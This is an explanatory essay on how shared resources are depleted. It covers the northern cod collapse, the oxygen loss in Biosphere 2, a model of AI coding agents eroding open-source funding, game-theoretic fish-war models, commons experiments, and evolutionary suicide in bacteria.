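The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. By 1978 they had fallen to about 140,000. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles and cut the share of foreign fleets, and its scientists recommended catches low enough to let the stock rebuild. Schijns and colleagues add that Canada also subsidised a fleet of its own, so fishing pressure on the cod eased little.

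*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, recounts that research surveys always suggested fewer fish than commercial catch rates did. The assessors usually settled on a number midway between the two, with no justification for that weighting. Commercial catch rates had more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but partly because the fleet had become more efficient. Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones. The assessors found the jump easy to believe because they already suspected that unusually cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 surveys too low.

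In 1987 the stock of cod aged four and over was estimated at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later work cut the figure for 1986 to about 60 percent of the earlier estimate, or roughly 0.9 million. The fleets caught about 250,000 tonnes in 1989, which is 17 percent of the larger estimate and 28 percent of the smaller one.

By early 1989 the assessors had found the mistake. Their usual rule now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year, but the quota was 235,000. Estimates at the time indicated that the larger catch would hold the stock steady but not let it rebuild, so ignorance can't fully explain the fishing from then on.

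*Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* describes a nearly 100-fold fall in the total weight of spawning cod before Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992. Researchers disagree about how much of this fall was due to fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model estimates that natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that peak, more than nine in ten of the older fish would die each year even if nobody fished. The department links high natural mortality to shortages of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, whose stock collapsed in 1991. It links the wider collapse of the ecosystem to extreme cold and overfishing.

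Assessors had already blamed the collapse on natural deaths in the early 1990s. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) noted that this conclusion came from an analysis that treated errors in survey counts as independent, and they built a model to test it. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concluded that heavier fishing caused the declines. Landings and survey hauls are measurements, but the size of the whole stock and the rate of natural deaths are model estimates. If hunger and cold killed most of the cod, that part of the decline counts as erosion only to the extent that fishing caused it.

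The assessment errors may also have mattered less than people usually think. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock from survey data alone. He agreed that commercial catch rates had inflated some years' estimates, but found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

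The commercial fishery reopened in 2024 after a 32-year closure. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in its healthy zone, but warns that it has lowered the benchmarks for that rating, so the rating has tended to improve more than the number of fish alone would justify. The department's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* (2026) sets a quota of 59,000 tonnes, about 7 percent of the 1968 catch.

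The long recovery resembles the green lake's, but it may have a different cause. The 1996 paper found that the few remaining spawners could still produce many potential replacements, which is evidence against a threshold in the cod's own breeding. But the cod depended on capelin, which have never returned to their earlier numbers. The fishery therefore depended on capelin too, and catch limits for cod did nothing to protect them.

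### Oxygen in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 is a glass and steel complex in Arizona, built to test whether people could live sealed inside with recycled air, water and food. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 for two years. Oxygen fell from about 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent by January 1993, which left the crew as short of oxygen as people living at about 4,000 metres. The managers then pumped in oxygen from outside.

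The builders had used soil rich in organic matter in the indoor farm so that crops would grow well. Microbes breaking down that matter used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. This should have produced a matching rise in carbon dioxide, which the crew was monitoring, but the rise was far smaller. In 1994 the geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues traced the missing carbon dioxide to the building's exposed concrete, which had absorbed it. The concrete kept carbon dioxide from building up, but it also locked away oxygen that plants could otherwise have released again.

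The oxygen readings and the carbon in the concrete are measurements, but the soil's contribution to the oxygen loss is an inference from adding up the sources and losses of each gas. As with the cod, the strategy itself did the damage, because the rich soil that fed the crew was also using up their oxygen. Unlike the cod assessors, the builders had no reading that indicated a problem with the concrete before they closed the doors.

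### Open-source software and AI coding tools

Programmers build most software partly from open-source packages, which anyone can use for free. Many of their maintainers earn money indirectly, when users visit the documentation and discover paid products, or when their reputation brings them work. AI coding agents now choose and assemble packages for their users, who may never learn which ones they rely on. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) ask what happens to the supply of packages if users stop visiting the documentation.

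They cite a study that found ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, by about 25 percent within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a package for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator reports that traffic to its documentation is down about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80 percent. Tailwind is a single business, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons too.

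The forecast of decline comes from a model in which AI makes packages easier to use, which makes new software cheaper to develop, but only direct users bring a package's maintainer any reward. If AI agents handle 70 percent of use, the reward per user falls by 70 percent. Development costs fall by only about 12 percent, so the reward could fall by at most 11 percent without reducing the number of developers who start new projects.

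In this model the damage comes after a period of improvement. At first only developers use AI, while everyone else still visits the maintainers' pages. With Koren and colleagues' preferred values, the number of developers starting projects then rises 16 percent. Once ordinary users switch as well, that number falls to 74 percent below its original level, and users are 36 percent worse off despite having better tools. Someone who judged the tools by the first stage would conclude they were good for open source.

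These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Koren and colleagues had no direct estimate of how readily users swap one package for another, so they borrowed a figure from video games. The baseline ties maintainers' whole reward to direct use, although many companies pay for open-source work in other ways. The model also treats human labour as the larger input in writing software, which becomes less accurate as AI agents do more of that work. As a remedy, Koren and colleagues mainly propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages.

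### Is it irrational not to know?

It seems harsh to call the builders of Biosphere 2 irrational because they didn't foresee what the concrete would do. Like the fisher who thinks the lake always refills, they acted coherently on what they believed. On this view, hidden dependencies give people a reason to do more research but don't show a defect in how they fit means to ends.

The usual reply is that people can know they have missed something without knowing what it is. Anyone who plans to seal eight people in a new kind of building for two years has good reason to expect surprises. A rational plan should include protection that doesn't depend on guessing the surprise, such as spare capacity, a shorter trial first, or a way to stop. Biosphere 2 had such protection because its managers could bring in oxygen from outside. A crew on Mars with the same beliefs would have needed a larger reserve.

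Past records are a poor guide to how much protection is enough. *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2017) warns that statistical models fitted to past data tend to underestimate the chance of a sudden shift, and that some shifts are unlike anything seen before. If a lake has always been clear, its records contain little information about how it could turn green. Trivedi and colleagues identify a related problem in AI, where the usual training methods assume that the world will respond the same way whatever the system does. More data from before the system's release would not correct this, because nobody had reacted to the system yet.

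The problem with this reply is that any plan, including doing nothing, might have an unknown dependency, so a general duty to allow for the unknown doesn't help anyone choose between plans. The formula for the value of waiting doesn't help either. The town could use it because it could list the outcomes, but nobody could have put a figure on the concrete in advance.

A more modest version of the reply is easier to defend. People should leave more room for error when they do something on a new scale, when they could not reverse it, and when the effects would take a long time to show. They can judge all three conditions without knowing what they have overlooked. The farms beside the lake would fail this standard if they held the load 2 percent below their best guess at the tipping point, because that margin makes sense only if they know the tipping point almost exactly.

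By this standard, the cod assessors have less of an excuse than the builders of Biosphere 2. For years their two sources of evidence produced different estimates, a sign that at least one was wrong. The assessors chose a figure between the two, which did nothing to explain the disagreement. They lacked information about the cod, but they already had evidence that their estimates were unreliable, and using it would have required better reasoning rather than another survey.

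## Why do agents who share a resource destroy it, and what stops them?

The cod assessors misjudged how many fish there were. A lake's fish stock can also decline when everyone who fishes there knows exactly how many fish it holds and how fast they breed, and values next year almost as much as this one. A single owner with that knowledge and patience would keep the lake well stocked, but several users may fail to because each controls only their own catch.

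### Open access

A lake is under open access when no one can keep others from fishing it. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most of what people call overexploitation at sea to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent is what a resource earns beyond the cost of the labour and equipment used to exploit it.

To see how the rent disappears, take a lake that can hold 100 fish, where the stock grows as in Clark's model with *r* at 80 percent a year. Keep the earlier costs, with one fish caught per day for every 50 in the lake and other work worth half a fish a day, so that fishing stops paying at 25 fish. If fishers hold the stock steady at *x* by catching exactly the year's growth, what remains after paying for their time is

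0.8(1 − *x*/100)(*x* − 25).

This surplus is largest when the stock is 62.5 fish, halfway between 25 and 100. A sole owner who values the future as much as the present therefore fishes 15 days a year and catches 18.75 fish, 11.25 more than those days could have earned elsewhere.

If the lake is open to everyone, newcomers will arrive because a day's fishing brings in 1.25 fish, more than twice what other work pays. Each newcomer reduces the stock for everyone else but bears almost none of that loss. People stop arriving only when the lake is down to 25 fish. Together they then fish for 30 days a year and catch 15 fish. This is twice the work for a smaller catch, and the surplus is zero.

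Patience makes no difference, because a fisher who leaves a fish to breed leaves it for whoever comes next. Better equipment makes things worse. If new boats double what a day's fishing catches, people keep coming until only 12.5 fish are left, and the yearly catch falls from 15 to 8.75.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". According to *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010), Hardin concluded that overuse was inevitable unless an outside authority imposed rules on users. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the idea was older. Hardin credited lectures that Lloyd gave in the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon.

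Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed because Hardin attributes the problem to people's free will in a world of limited capacity, and so favours coercion as the solution. Gordon's analysis suggests a narrower diagnosis, that the surplus disappears because anyone may enter. Users who can keep newcomers out therefore remove one cause of the damage, even without help from an outside authority.

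### Two countries and one stock

Even when newcomers are kept out, the people already using a resource still compete with each other. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same stock. Each country affects the other only through the fish it removes, because the two do not compete on price.

An unfished sea holds a stock of 1. If the countries leave an amount *y* in the water, the next stock is *y*ᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1, so a small stock grows by a larger factor than a large one. Each country cares about proportional changes in its catch, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 2 to 4. It gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the current one.

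Each country's best plan is to take (1 − αδ)/(αδ) times whatever will remain after both have fished. With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, that ratio is about 1.22. A sole owner takes 1.22 parts for every part left, which leaves 1 part in 2.22, or 45 percent of the stock. Two countries each take 1.22 parts for every part left, which leaves 1 part in 3.44, or 29 percent. In general, a sole owner leaves the share αδ and two rivals leave αδ/(2 − αδ). When α is 0.5, the stock settles at a level equal to the share left, which here is 0.45 for the sole owner and about 0.29 for the rivals.

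Each country ends up catching about 0.103 a period, less than the 0.124 it would get from half of the sole owner's catch. But a country that holds back alone gains little, because its rival's best response is to take 55 of every 100 fish it spares.

More patience raises both figures but doesn't close the gap. Even with δ at 1, two rivals leave a third of the stock, while a sole owner would leave half. The rivals leave as much as a sole owner with a δ of 2/3 would.

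This result is a problem for the claim that any rational agent with a long horizon will preserve what it depends on. Impatience could explain why the owner with δ at 0.4 ran down a lake, but it can't explain this result, which holds however patient the countries are. The countries do keep the stock from extinction, but the model almost guarantees this because a catch of zero would be infinitely bad for them and a small stock recovers quickly. If preserving a stock means only keeping some of it alive, the claim still holds, but it no longer rules out much of the damage that people worry about.

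The stock falls further when more countries fish it. Five countries with the same α and δ leave only 14 percent. *Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries and to coalitions among them. Coalitions are hard to start because most of the long-run benefit can go to the countries that refuse to join. If three of the five countries agree to fish as one, the model has three players instead of five, and the stock rises from 0.14 to 0.21. Each outsider's long-run catch rises from 0.024 to 0.056 a period. Each member's catch falls to 0.019, because the three members together catch only as much as one outsider and split it.

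### When restraint can hold

In the fish war, each country bases its catch only on the current stock. Countries that meet year after year can also make their restraint depend on what the others did last time. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) uses repeated-game theory to examine when a credible threat of retaliation can enforce cooperation.

The answer is easy to work out for the original lake, where the fish left after each harvest double up to a limit of 100. Let *n* users agree to take 50/*n* fish each. If anyone takes more, the others strip whatever is left in the next round. A user who keeps to the agreement gets 50/*n* fish a round for ever, which is worth (50/*n*)/(1 − δ). A user who breaks it may as well take everything the others leave, which is

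100 − 50(*n* − 1)/*n* = 50(*n* + 1)/*n*.

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ *n* + 1, or

δ ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1).

For one user this gives 1/2, the same as for the sole owner. For five users it gives 5/6, because each can grab 60 fish now by giving up 10 a round for ever.

A sole owner conserves the fish when they grow at a rate *g* greater than the discount rate ρ. With *n* users, conservation requires ρ to be no higher than *g*/*n*.

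| Users | Smallest δ on the lake | Highest discount rate on the lake | Highest discount rate if fish grow 5% a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 20% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.25% |

Five people as patient as ordinary savers could share a lake without destroying its fish stock if the fish doubled in number every round. Twenty fleets hunting a whale population that grows by 5 percent a year would need to be more patient than almost any business to keep from destroying it.

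Users who meet this condition can still destroy the lake. If each of five users expects the other four to strip it, each does best to take a fifth of the fish before they are gone, however patient that user is. It is an equilibrium for everyone to hold back, and also for everyone to strip the lake, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. Enough patience makes the equilibrium of restraint possible, but users may still not know which of the two the others will follow.

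The further δ is above the threshold, the less a user needs to trust the others in order to hold back. Suppose the other four will either all hold back forever or all strip the lake now. If δ is 0.9, a user should hold back when the chance that the others will hold back is above 20 percent. If δ is 0.85, just over the threshold, that chance has to be above 60 percent.

The threat to strip the lake after a breach is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would punish everyone, including those who kept the agreement. They would all prefer to forgive and start again, but if everyone expects forgiveness, the threat deters nobody. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) examines this problem in the fish war by looking for agreements that the players would not want to renegotiate. The users must also be able to tell a breach from a bad year, since a cold winter can shrink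 the stock much as overfishing does.

A threat milder than emptying the sea can be enough to prevent overfishing. In the two-country fish war with α at 0.5, the threat could be that both countries go back to fishing as rivals after any breach. It is then worthwhile for both to follow the sole owner's plan and split the catch equally if δ is above about 0.55. Rivalry harms each country far less than an empty sea would, and neither could gain by changing its fishing alone, because each is already doing its best against the other.

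### Bandits and their subjects

The shared resource that agents destroy may be other people's willingness to work. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares roving bandits, who plunder and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles in one territory and allows nobody else to steal there. Competing roving bandits have open access to harvests and workshops, much as fishers can have open access to fish. People then have little reason to produce anything that someone will soon take, so there is little to steal.

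A stationary bandit takes only part of what people produce, because they will then produce more for him to tax. He also gains by protecting them and by paying for things that raise their income. If a third of any extra income reaches him in taxes, he will spend on roads or courts until the last dollar spent raises the country's income by three dollars. Olson got the idea from Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed bandits. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandit White Wolf.

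A monopoly makes a ruler careful only if he expects to keep it. Olson's rule is that a ruler gains by seizing any asset that will yield less in tax over his remaining time in power than it is worth now. If a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects twelve more years in power should tax it, and one who expects seven should seize it. A ruler with no reason to think about the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Olson suggests that subjects have therefore had good reason to wish a king a long life and an heir.

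Unlike fish, a ruler's subjects can guess how long he will last. If they expect him to seize their mills, they stop building them, so the damage begins before he takes anything. An absolute ruler can promise never to seize the mills, but he can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to it. Even a patient ruler therefore loses investment, because his subjects suspect that he or his successor might become impatient.

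The theory explains why a ruler would protect his subjects' productivity, but not why he would care about them as people. Olson likens the stationary bandit to a rancher who waters his cattle, and notes that the ruler still takes as much as he can get. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that much of the argument assumes a ruler behaves like a profit-maximising firm, which poorly describes Stalin or Mao. Olson allows for rulers who want military power and prestige more than comfort. But if a ruler wants something that requires ruining his subjects, a long reign gives him more time to ruin them.

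Olson also doubts that large groups can reach agreements like the one on the lake. In a band of a few families, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit of peace and can respond when another stops cooperating. In a society of a million, a person who contributes to a common good gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson writes that no one has ever found a large society whose members established order by agreement.

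### Talking and punishing

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying smaller groups, such as villages that share pastures, forests or irrigation water. Janssen and colleagues, including Ostrom, report that many such groups made their own rules and avoided overuse, while others failed. Groups are more likely to succeed if they depend on the resource, can meet occasionally to discuss it, and can make their own agreements. Ostrom is best known for the "design principles" she drew from arrangements that had lasted. They include clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that users help to write, monitoring, and penalties that start small.

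These features address the weak points in the lake model. Clear limits keep *n* from growing, monitoring helps people distinguish a breach from a bad year, and small penalties let the group respond to a breach without wrecking the resource. The successful cases refute Hardin's claim that overuse is inevitable, but they can't show which features caused the success. Groups whose members already trusted each other may have found all of these features easier to adopt.

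Experiments can test the features separately. Janssen and colleagues put 165 people into 33 groups of five. Each group shared a computer grid that began with 210 tokens, worth 2 cents each, and players moved around it collecting tokens in real time for four minutes. New tokens grew faster where some had been left. A group that took everything at once would collect only a few more than 210 tokens, while the best plan would yield about 665. As on the lake with a known last round, the best plan was to keep the grid about half full for most of the period and strip it at the end.

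The groups played six periods, and in three of them they could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, depending on the treatment, they could send text messages before starting, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Half the groups played the restricted periods first and the rest played them last.

Groups that began without being able to talk or punish each other emptied the grid within about 90 seconds. They emptied it faster in the second and third periods than in the first, so experience alone didn't teach them to hold back. When groups could talk, they collected an estimated 92 more tokens a period, and the gain grew with practice. They often agreed to collect nothing for a set time so the tokens could spread. Groups that had talked in the first three periods also did better in the last three, when they could no longer talk.

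Punishment without talk added an estimated 4 tokens, too few to distinguish from zero. A player who loses two tokens without explanation can't tell whether the offence was going too fast, taking too much or collecting in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down if the group had been able to talk, but otherwise behaved like everyone else. Many players also hesitated to punish because they feared retaliation, and 13 percent of those punished in silent periods retaliated.

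Groups that could both talk and punish did well while they could do both, but their cooperation did not last as long afterwards. Cooperation dropped only in groups that had used punishment. Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishing wears down the agreements people have made. But groups whose agreements were already failing may have had more reason to punish, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because the players chose whether to punish. Earlier experiments, in which resources did not move or regrow in this way, often found that punishment raised the group's total harvest.

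Game theorists call non-binding messages like these "cheap talk". On the lake with no last round, talk could help patient, selfish players settle on restraint instead of stripping it. But these players knew when each period would end, which gives selfish players a reason to grab early, before the others do. Their restraint suggests that some of them cared about keeping their word or about the group. In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen likewise argues that a theory of selfish rational actors cannot explain what people do in such settings. He turns instead to trust, reputation and conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as others do.

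### Leaving something for the next group

Retaliation can't protect people who have not arrived yet. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem with a game in which five people share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Players gain nothing by holding back, so a purely selfish player would always take 20.

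When each person chose alone, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still failed quickly. Only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had been refilled. Two full pools reached the third group, and none reached the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote. All five members proposed an amount, and each received the median. All 20 pools lasted to the end of the game.

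The voting rule would have helped even if people had behaved the same way. If each person has a 68 percent chance of cooperating, and everyone takes either 10 or 20, a group choosing individually needs all five members to cooperate to sustain the resource, which happens about 15 percent of the time. A group that votes needs only three, which happens about 81 percent of the time. Voting also changed how people behaved, since nobody could end up with less than the others for holding back. The share of cooperators rose to 88 percent, which raises the chance of having at least three in a group of five to about 99 percent.

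Voting worked well only when it bound everyone. In another version, three members were bound by a vote among themselves while two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' actual choices, only 1.5 percent of these pools were still full after 15 groups, compared with 84 percent under full voting. These figures are equivalent to a pool surviving each group about 76 percent of the time instead of nearly 99 percent. A rule that works three times out of four can look successful to the people who live under it and still almost guarantee that the pool is eventually empty. The two unbound members have the same advantage as the two countries that stay out of the fishing coalition.

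Voting also remained fairly effective when restraint required people to give up more. Each time Hauser and colleagues lowered the sustainable limit by 10 units, the chance that a group would sustain its pool fell by about 15 percentage points. It fell by less than 5 points when they lowered the probability of another group following from 80 to 70 percent.

The experimenters imposed the vote, so the players didn't have to set it up or persuade each other to accept it. The results therefore show what a binding vote can do once a group has one. Hauser and colleagues add that, across 128 countries, more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies even after adjusting for income and several other differences, but other factors could explain that correlation. The players were also protecting the pool for strangers, so their restraint is evidence of generosity rather than of prudence about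 something they themselves depended on.

### Managed and unmanaged fisheries

The FAO's 2026 assessment gives some idea of how often people solve these problems at sea. It classes 62.4 percent of fish stocks as sustainably fished in 2023. Ozturhan (2026) reports in *Habitat loss, pollution, climate change among top threats to world fisheries* that the figure for 2021 was 64.5 percent. Comparisons with older editions are less reliable because those covered about 500 stocks, and Mongabay notes that much of the later increase in the number of stocks comes from dividing stocks that the FAO once counted as one. Mediterranean hake, for instance, went from one stock to twelve.

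UNEP's *Sustainable fish stocks, % (SDG 14.4.1)* (2024) counts a stock as sustainable if it is at least as large as the stock that gives the largest sustainable yield. By this standard the open-access lake, with 25 fish out of 100, is overfished and the sole owner's lake, with 62.5, is sustainable. But in Clark's model, an informed owner whose costs don't depend on the stock keeps it below that size unless the discount rate is zero. The 37.6 percent of stocks that the FAO classes as overfished may therefore include some that a single owner would have fished just as hard, so the figure doesn't show how many stocks are low because of rivalry.

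The FAO reports in its announcement, *SOFIA 2026* (2026), that wild catches have stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s. It attributes this to ecological limits and effective management of some stocks. But a steady total is weak evidence of healthy stocks, because fleets may be moving from one depleted species to the next.

The FAO's Manuel Barange told UN News (2025) that "management works". In the FAO's 2025 review, more than 90 percent of fish stocks off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada were sustainably fished, as were over 85 percent around Australia and New Zealand and all Antarctic stocks, which are subject to strict international rules. However, authority over a fishery is not enough to protect it, since Canada already controlled most of the northern cod's waters when the stock collapsed.

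Tuna and sharks make a closer comparison, because tuna fleets often catch sharks by accident. World Fishing reports that 57 percent of assessed stocks of highly migratory sharks are sustainable, compared with 87 percent for tuna. These sharks lack consistent international management, but they also breed slowly, and on the *g*/*n* rule slow growth alone makes restraint harder to sustain. The comparison suggests that management matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap management explains.

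Barange told Mongabay that insufficient management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. He said it persists partly because valuable stocks such as tuna attract money for surveys and enforcement, while setting up management for a cheap fish like the Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". Open access makes this worse because, by Gordon's argument, it leaves no surplus that could pay for rules. On the open-access lake, restoring the sole owner's plan would be worth 11.25 fish a year. If watching the lake and enforcing the limits cost more than that, the users would be better off leaving it overfished.

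## Can selection favour strategies that destroy their own basis?

Natural selection can deplete what a species lives on, because a variant spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours under present conditions, whatever this does to the population later. This process requires no reasoning, unlike the choices of fishers on an open-access lake, who can see the stock falling and still have a reason to keep fishing. Selection therefore lets us test whether success now predicts survival.

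Biologists now have models in which selection drives a viable population to extinction, which they call evolutionary suicide. Darwin thought selection would never produce anything harmful to the creature that has it.

### How a population evolves to extinction

*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes consumers that live on a prey species which dies out if it becomes too scarce. The consumers differ in how intensively they harvest. All of them face the same supply of prey and the same competition, so a mutant that harvests a little harder always leaves more offspring than the rest. Its descendants take over and prey becomes scarcer for everyone, but the next mutant that harvests even harder has the same advantage.

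Suppose the prey settles at 100 when there are no consumers and dies out by itself below 12.5, and the consumers die only from competing with each other. The model's equations then give these results:

| Harvesting intensity (breaking point = 100) | Prey | Consumers (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 80 | 91 |
| 79 | 60 | 99 |
| 97 | 40 | 81 |
| 100 | 31 | 64 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |

Just before the collapse, the consumers are still at nearly two-thirds of their peak. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a proof that evolutionary suicide requires a sudden collapse like this. If the population instead shrank smoothly to zero, a mutant too greedy to persist would arrive when it had almost no competitors left. It would not spread, because it could not survive even alone.

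Parvinen and Dieckmann showed that selection can ruin a population even if it always increases some fixed measure of performance, which published work had also seemed to rule out. When they removed the direct competition between consumers, selection always favoured the consumer that could break even on the least prey. With the prey described above, numbers begin to swing once that break-even level falls below 50. The swings grow as harvesting intensifies, until the prey falls too low to recover.

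### Cheating bacteria

Evolutionary suicide is common in models, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that empirical researchers have paid it little attention. One exception is an experiment by Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, on the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become spores. The cells coordinate this with chemical signals. Some strains, called cheaters, fail to make a necessary signal. They produce few or no spores alone but more than their share when mixed with cooperators.

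According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's page on the experiment, the researchers used three different cheaters, each starting as 1 percent of a mixture with cooperators. The mixtures went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation.

To see how cheating can lead to a crash, suppose a cheater is four times as likely as a cooperator to become a spore, and a mixture's total yield is proportional to its share of cooperators. Cheaters then make up 1, 4, 14, 39 and 72 percent of the population at the start of the five cycles, and the yields are 99, 96, 86, 61 and 28 percent of what pure cooperators would produce. The cheaters' share grows in every cycle, including the fifth, when most of the population is lost.

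Some of the real cheaters coexisted with cooperators for long periods, because their advantage depended on how common they were. Others caused crashes in which the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* notes that laboratory cheaters have sometimes caused complete extinctions, though its own experiments test how far cheating depends on what the bacteria ate beforehand.

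One cheater mutated into a new kind of cooperator, named Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperator, and the cheater it came from could not exploit it. So selection can repair the damage, but only if a suitable mutation appears before the population dies out.

The experimenters supplied the cheaters and kept the populations well mixed, so the results show that cheating can ruin populations, but not how often it does so in soil. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that one cheater, when mixed with 23 natural strains from around the world, could not exploit distantly related ones as it did its close relative.

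### Bacteria that acidify their surroundings

A population can also kill itself without any contest between variants. For *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in a medium containing 1 percent glucose. As the bacteria fed, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours the researchers found no viable cells. When the researchers added enough buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the bacteria survived, which is good evidence that the acid had killed them.

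Slowing growth could also save the populations, which survived on less sugar or with moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt. At an intermediate level of buffer, dense populations died but sparse ones survived. When Ratzke and colleagues moved a hundredth of each of these cultures into fresh medium every day, population size rose and fell repeatedly. The fresh medium matters because the experimenters were replacing what the populations depended on each day.

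Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 soil strains and tested 21 of those that changed acidity most. Five of the 21 killed themselves in weakly buffered conditions but grew in strongly buffered ones. The proportion among all soil bacteria is presumably lower, since the researchers selected strong acid and alkali producers.

The experiment doesn't show that selection produced this behaviour. Ratzke and colleagues only speculate that a bacterium that uses glucose quickly outgrows slower neighbours and so spreads a behaviour that kills them all. The behaviour may also be less dangerous in soil, where other species live nearby. In *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria*, a *Bacillus* strain grown alone lowered the pH of its medium from 7.0 to 4.1, and almost all the cells died within two days. With a partner species present, the pH stayed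 near 7.9 and the strain survived.

### When the environment changes what pays

In these examples the ruined environment kills its users, but a ruined environment can also change which behaviour selection favours. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models this with two linked equations. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) restates and extends them.

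The first equation describes the share of cooperators, which grows when they do better than defectors and shrinks when they do worse. Each strategy's payoff is an average of its payoffs in a depleted environment and a full one, weighted by how full the environment is. The second equation describes the environment, which cooperators restore and defectors deplete. If a cooperator restores it twice as fast as a defector depletes it, the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates. Both the share of cooperators and the state of the environment change more slowly when they are near their minimum or maximum.

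Suppose defection does better in a rich environment and cooperation does better in a depleted one. Defectors spread while the environment is rich and deplete it. Cooperators then spread and restore it, which gives defectors the advantage again.

Whether these cycles die down depends on the payoffs. In Lin and Weitz's example, defecting in a full environment has an advantage over cooperating of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If cooperating in a depleted environment has an advantage of 1 against either, the system settles with a third of the population cooperating and the environment 43 percent full. If that advantage is 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, each swing is wider than the last. Raising the advantage against a defector to 2 makes the swings die down again. The system steadies when cooperating is rewarded enough while most others are still defecting.

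The widening cycles end in a finite population, although they look like repeated recovery. In Lin and Weitz's simulations of 10,000 individuals, chance eventually pushed the system to an extreme from which it could not return. The model also assumes, optimistically, that cooperators can restore the environment from any level above zero. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the environment dynamics of its own and finds that the outcome then depends on how fast strategies change relative to the environment. In the original model, this relative speed doesn't determine whether the cycles persist.

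### Losing a partner

Selection can favour restraint when the damage comes back to the individual that caused it. *The Consequences of Switching Strategies in a Two-Player Iterated Survival Game* (Salagnac and Wakeley, 2020) studies two players who face a series of dangers together. If one dies, the other must face the remaining rounds alone.

In the main example, each player survives a round with probability 0.97 if both cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator survives with probability 0.99, but the cooperator's chance drops to 0.94. Defecting is always safer within the round, but it makes the defector more likely to have no partner in the next one.

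Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds, the partner always cooperates, and a lone player survives each round with probability 0.9. A player who always cooperates has a 7.8 percent chance of surviving the whole game, and one who always defects has a 7.1 percent chance. The best plan is to cooperate for 34 rounds and defect for the last 16, which gives an 8.5 percent chance. In a 500-round game the player should still defect only in the last 16 rounds, because the best time to start defecting depends on how many rounds are left to spend alone.

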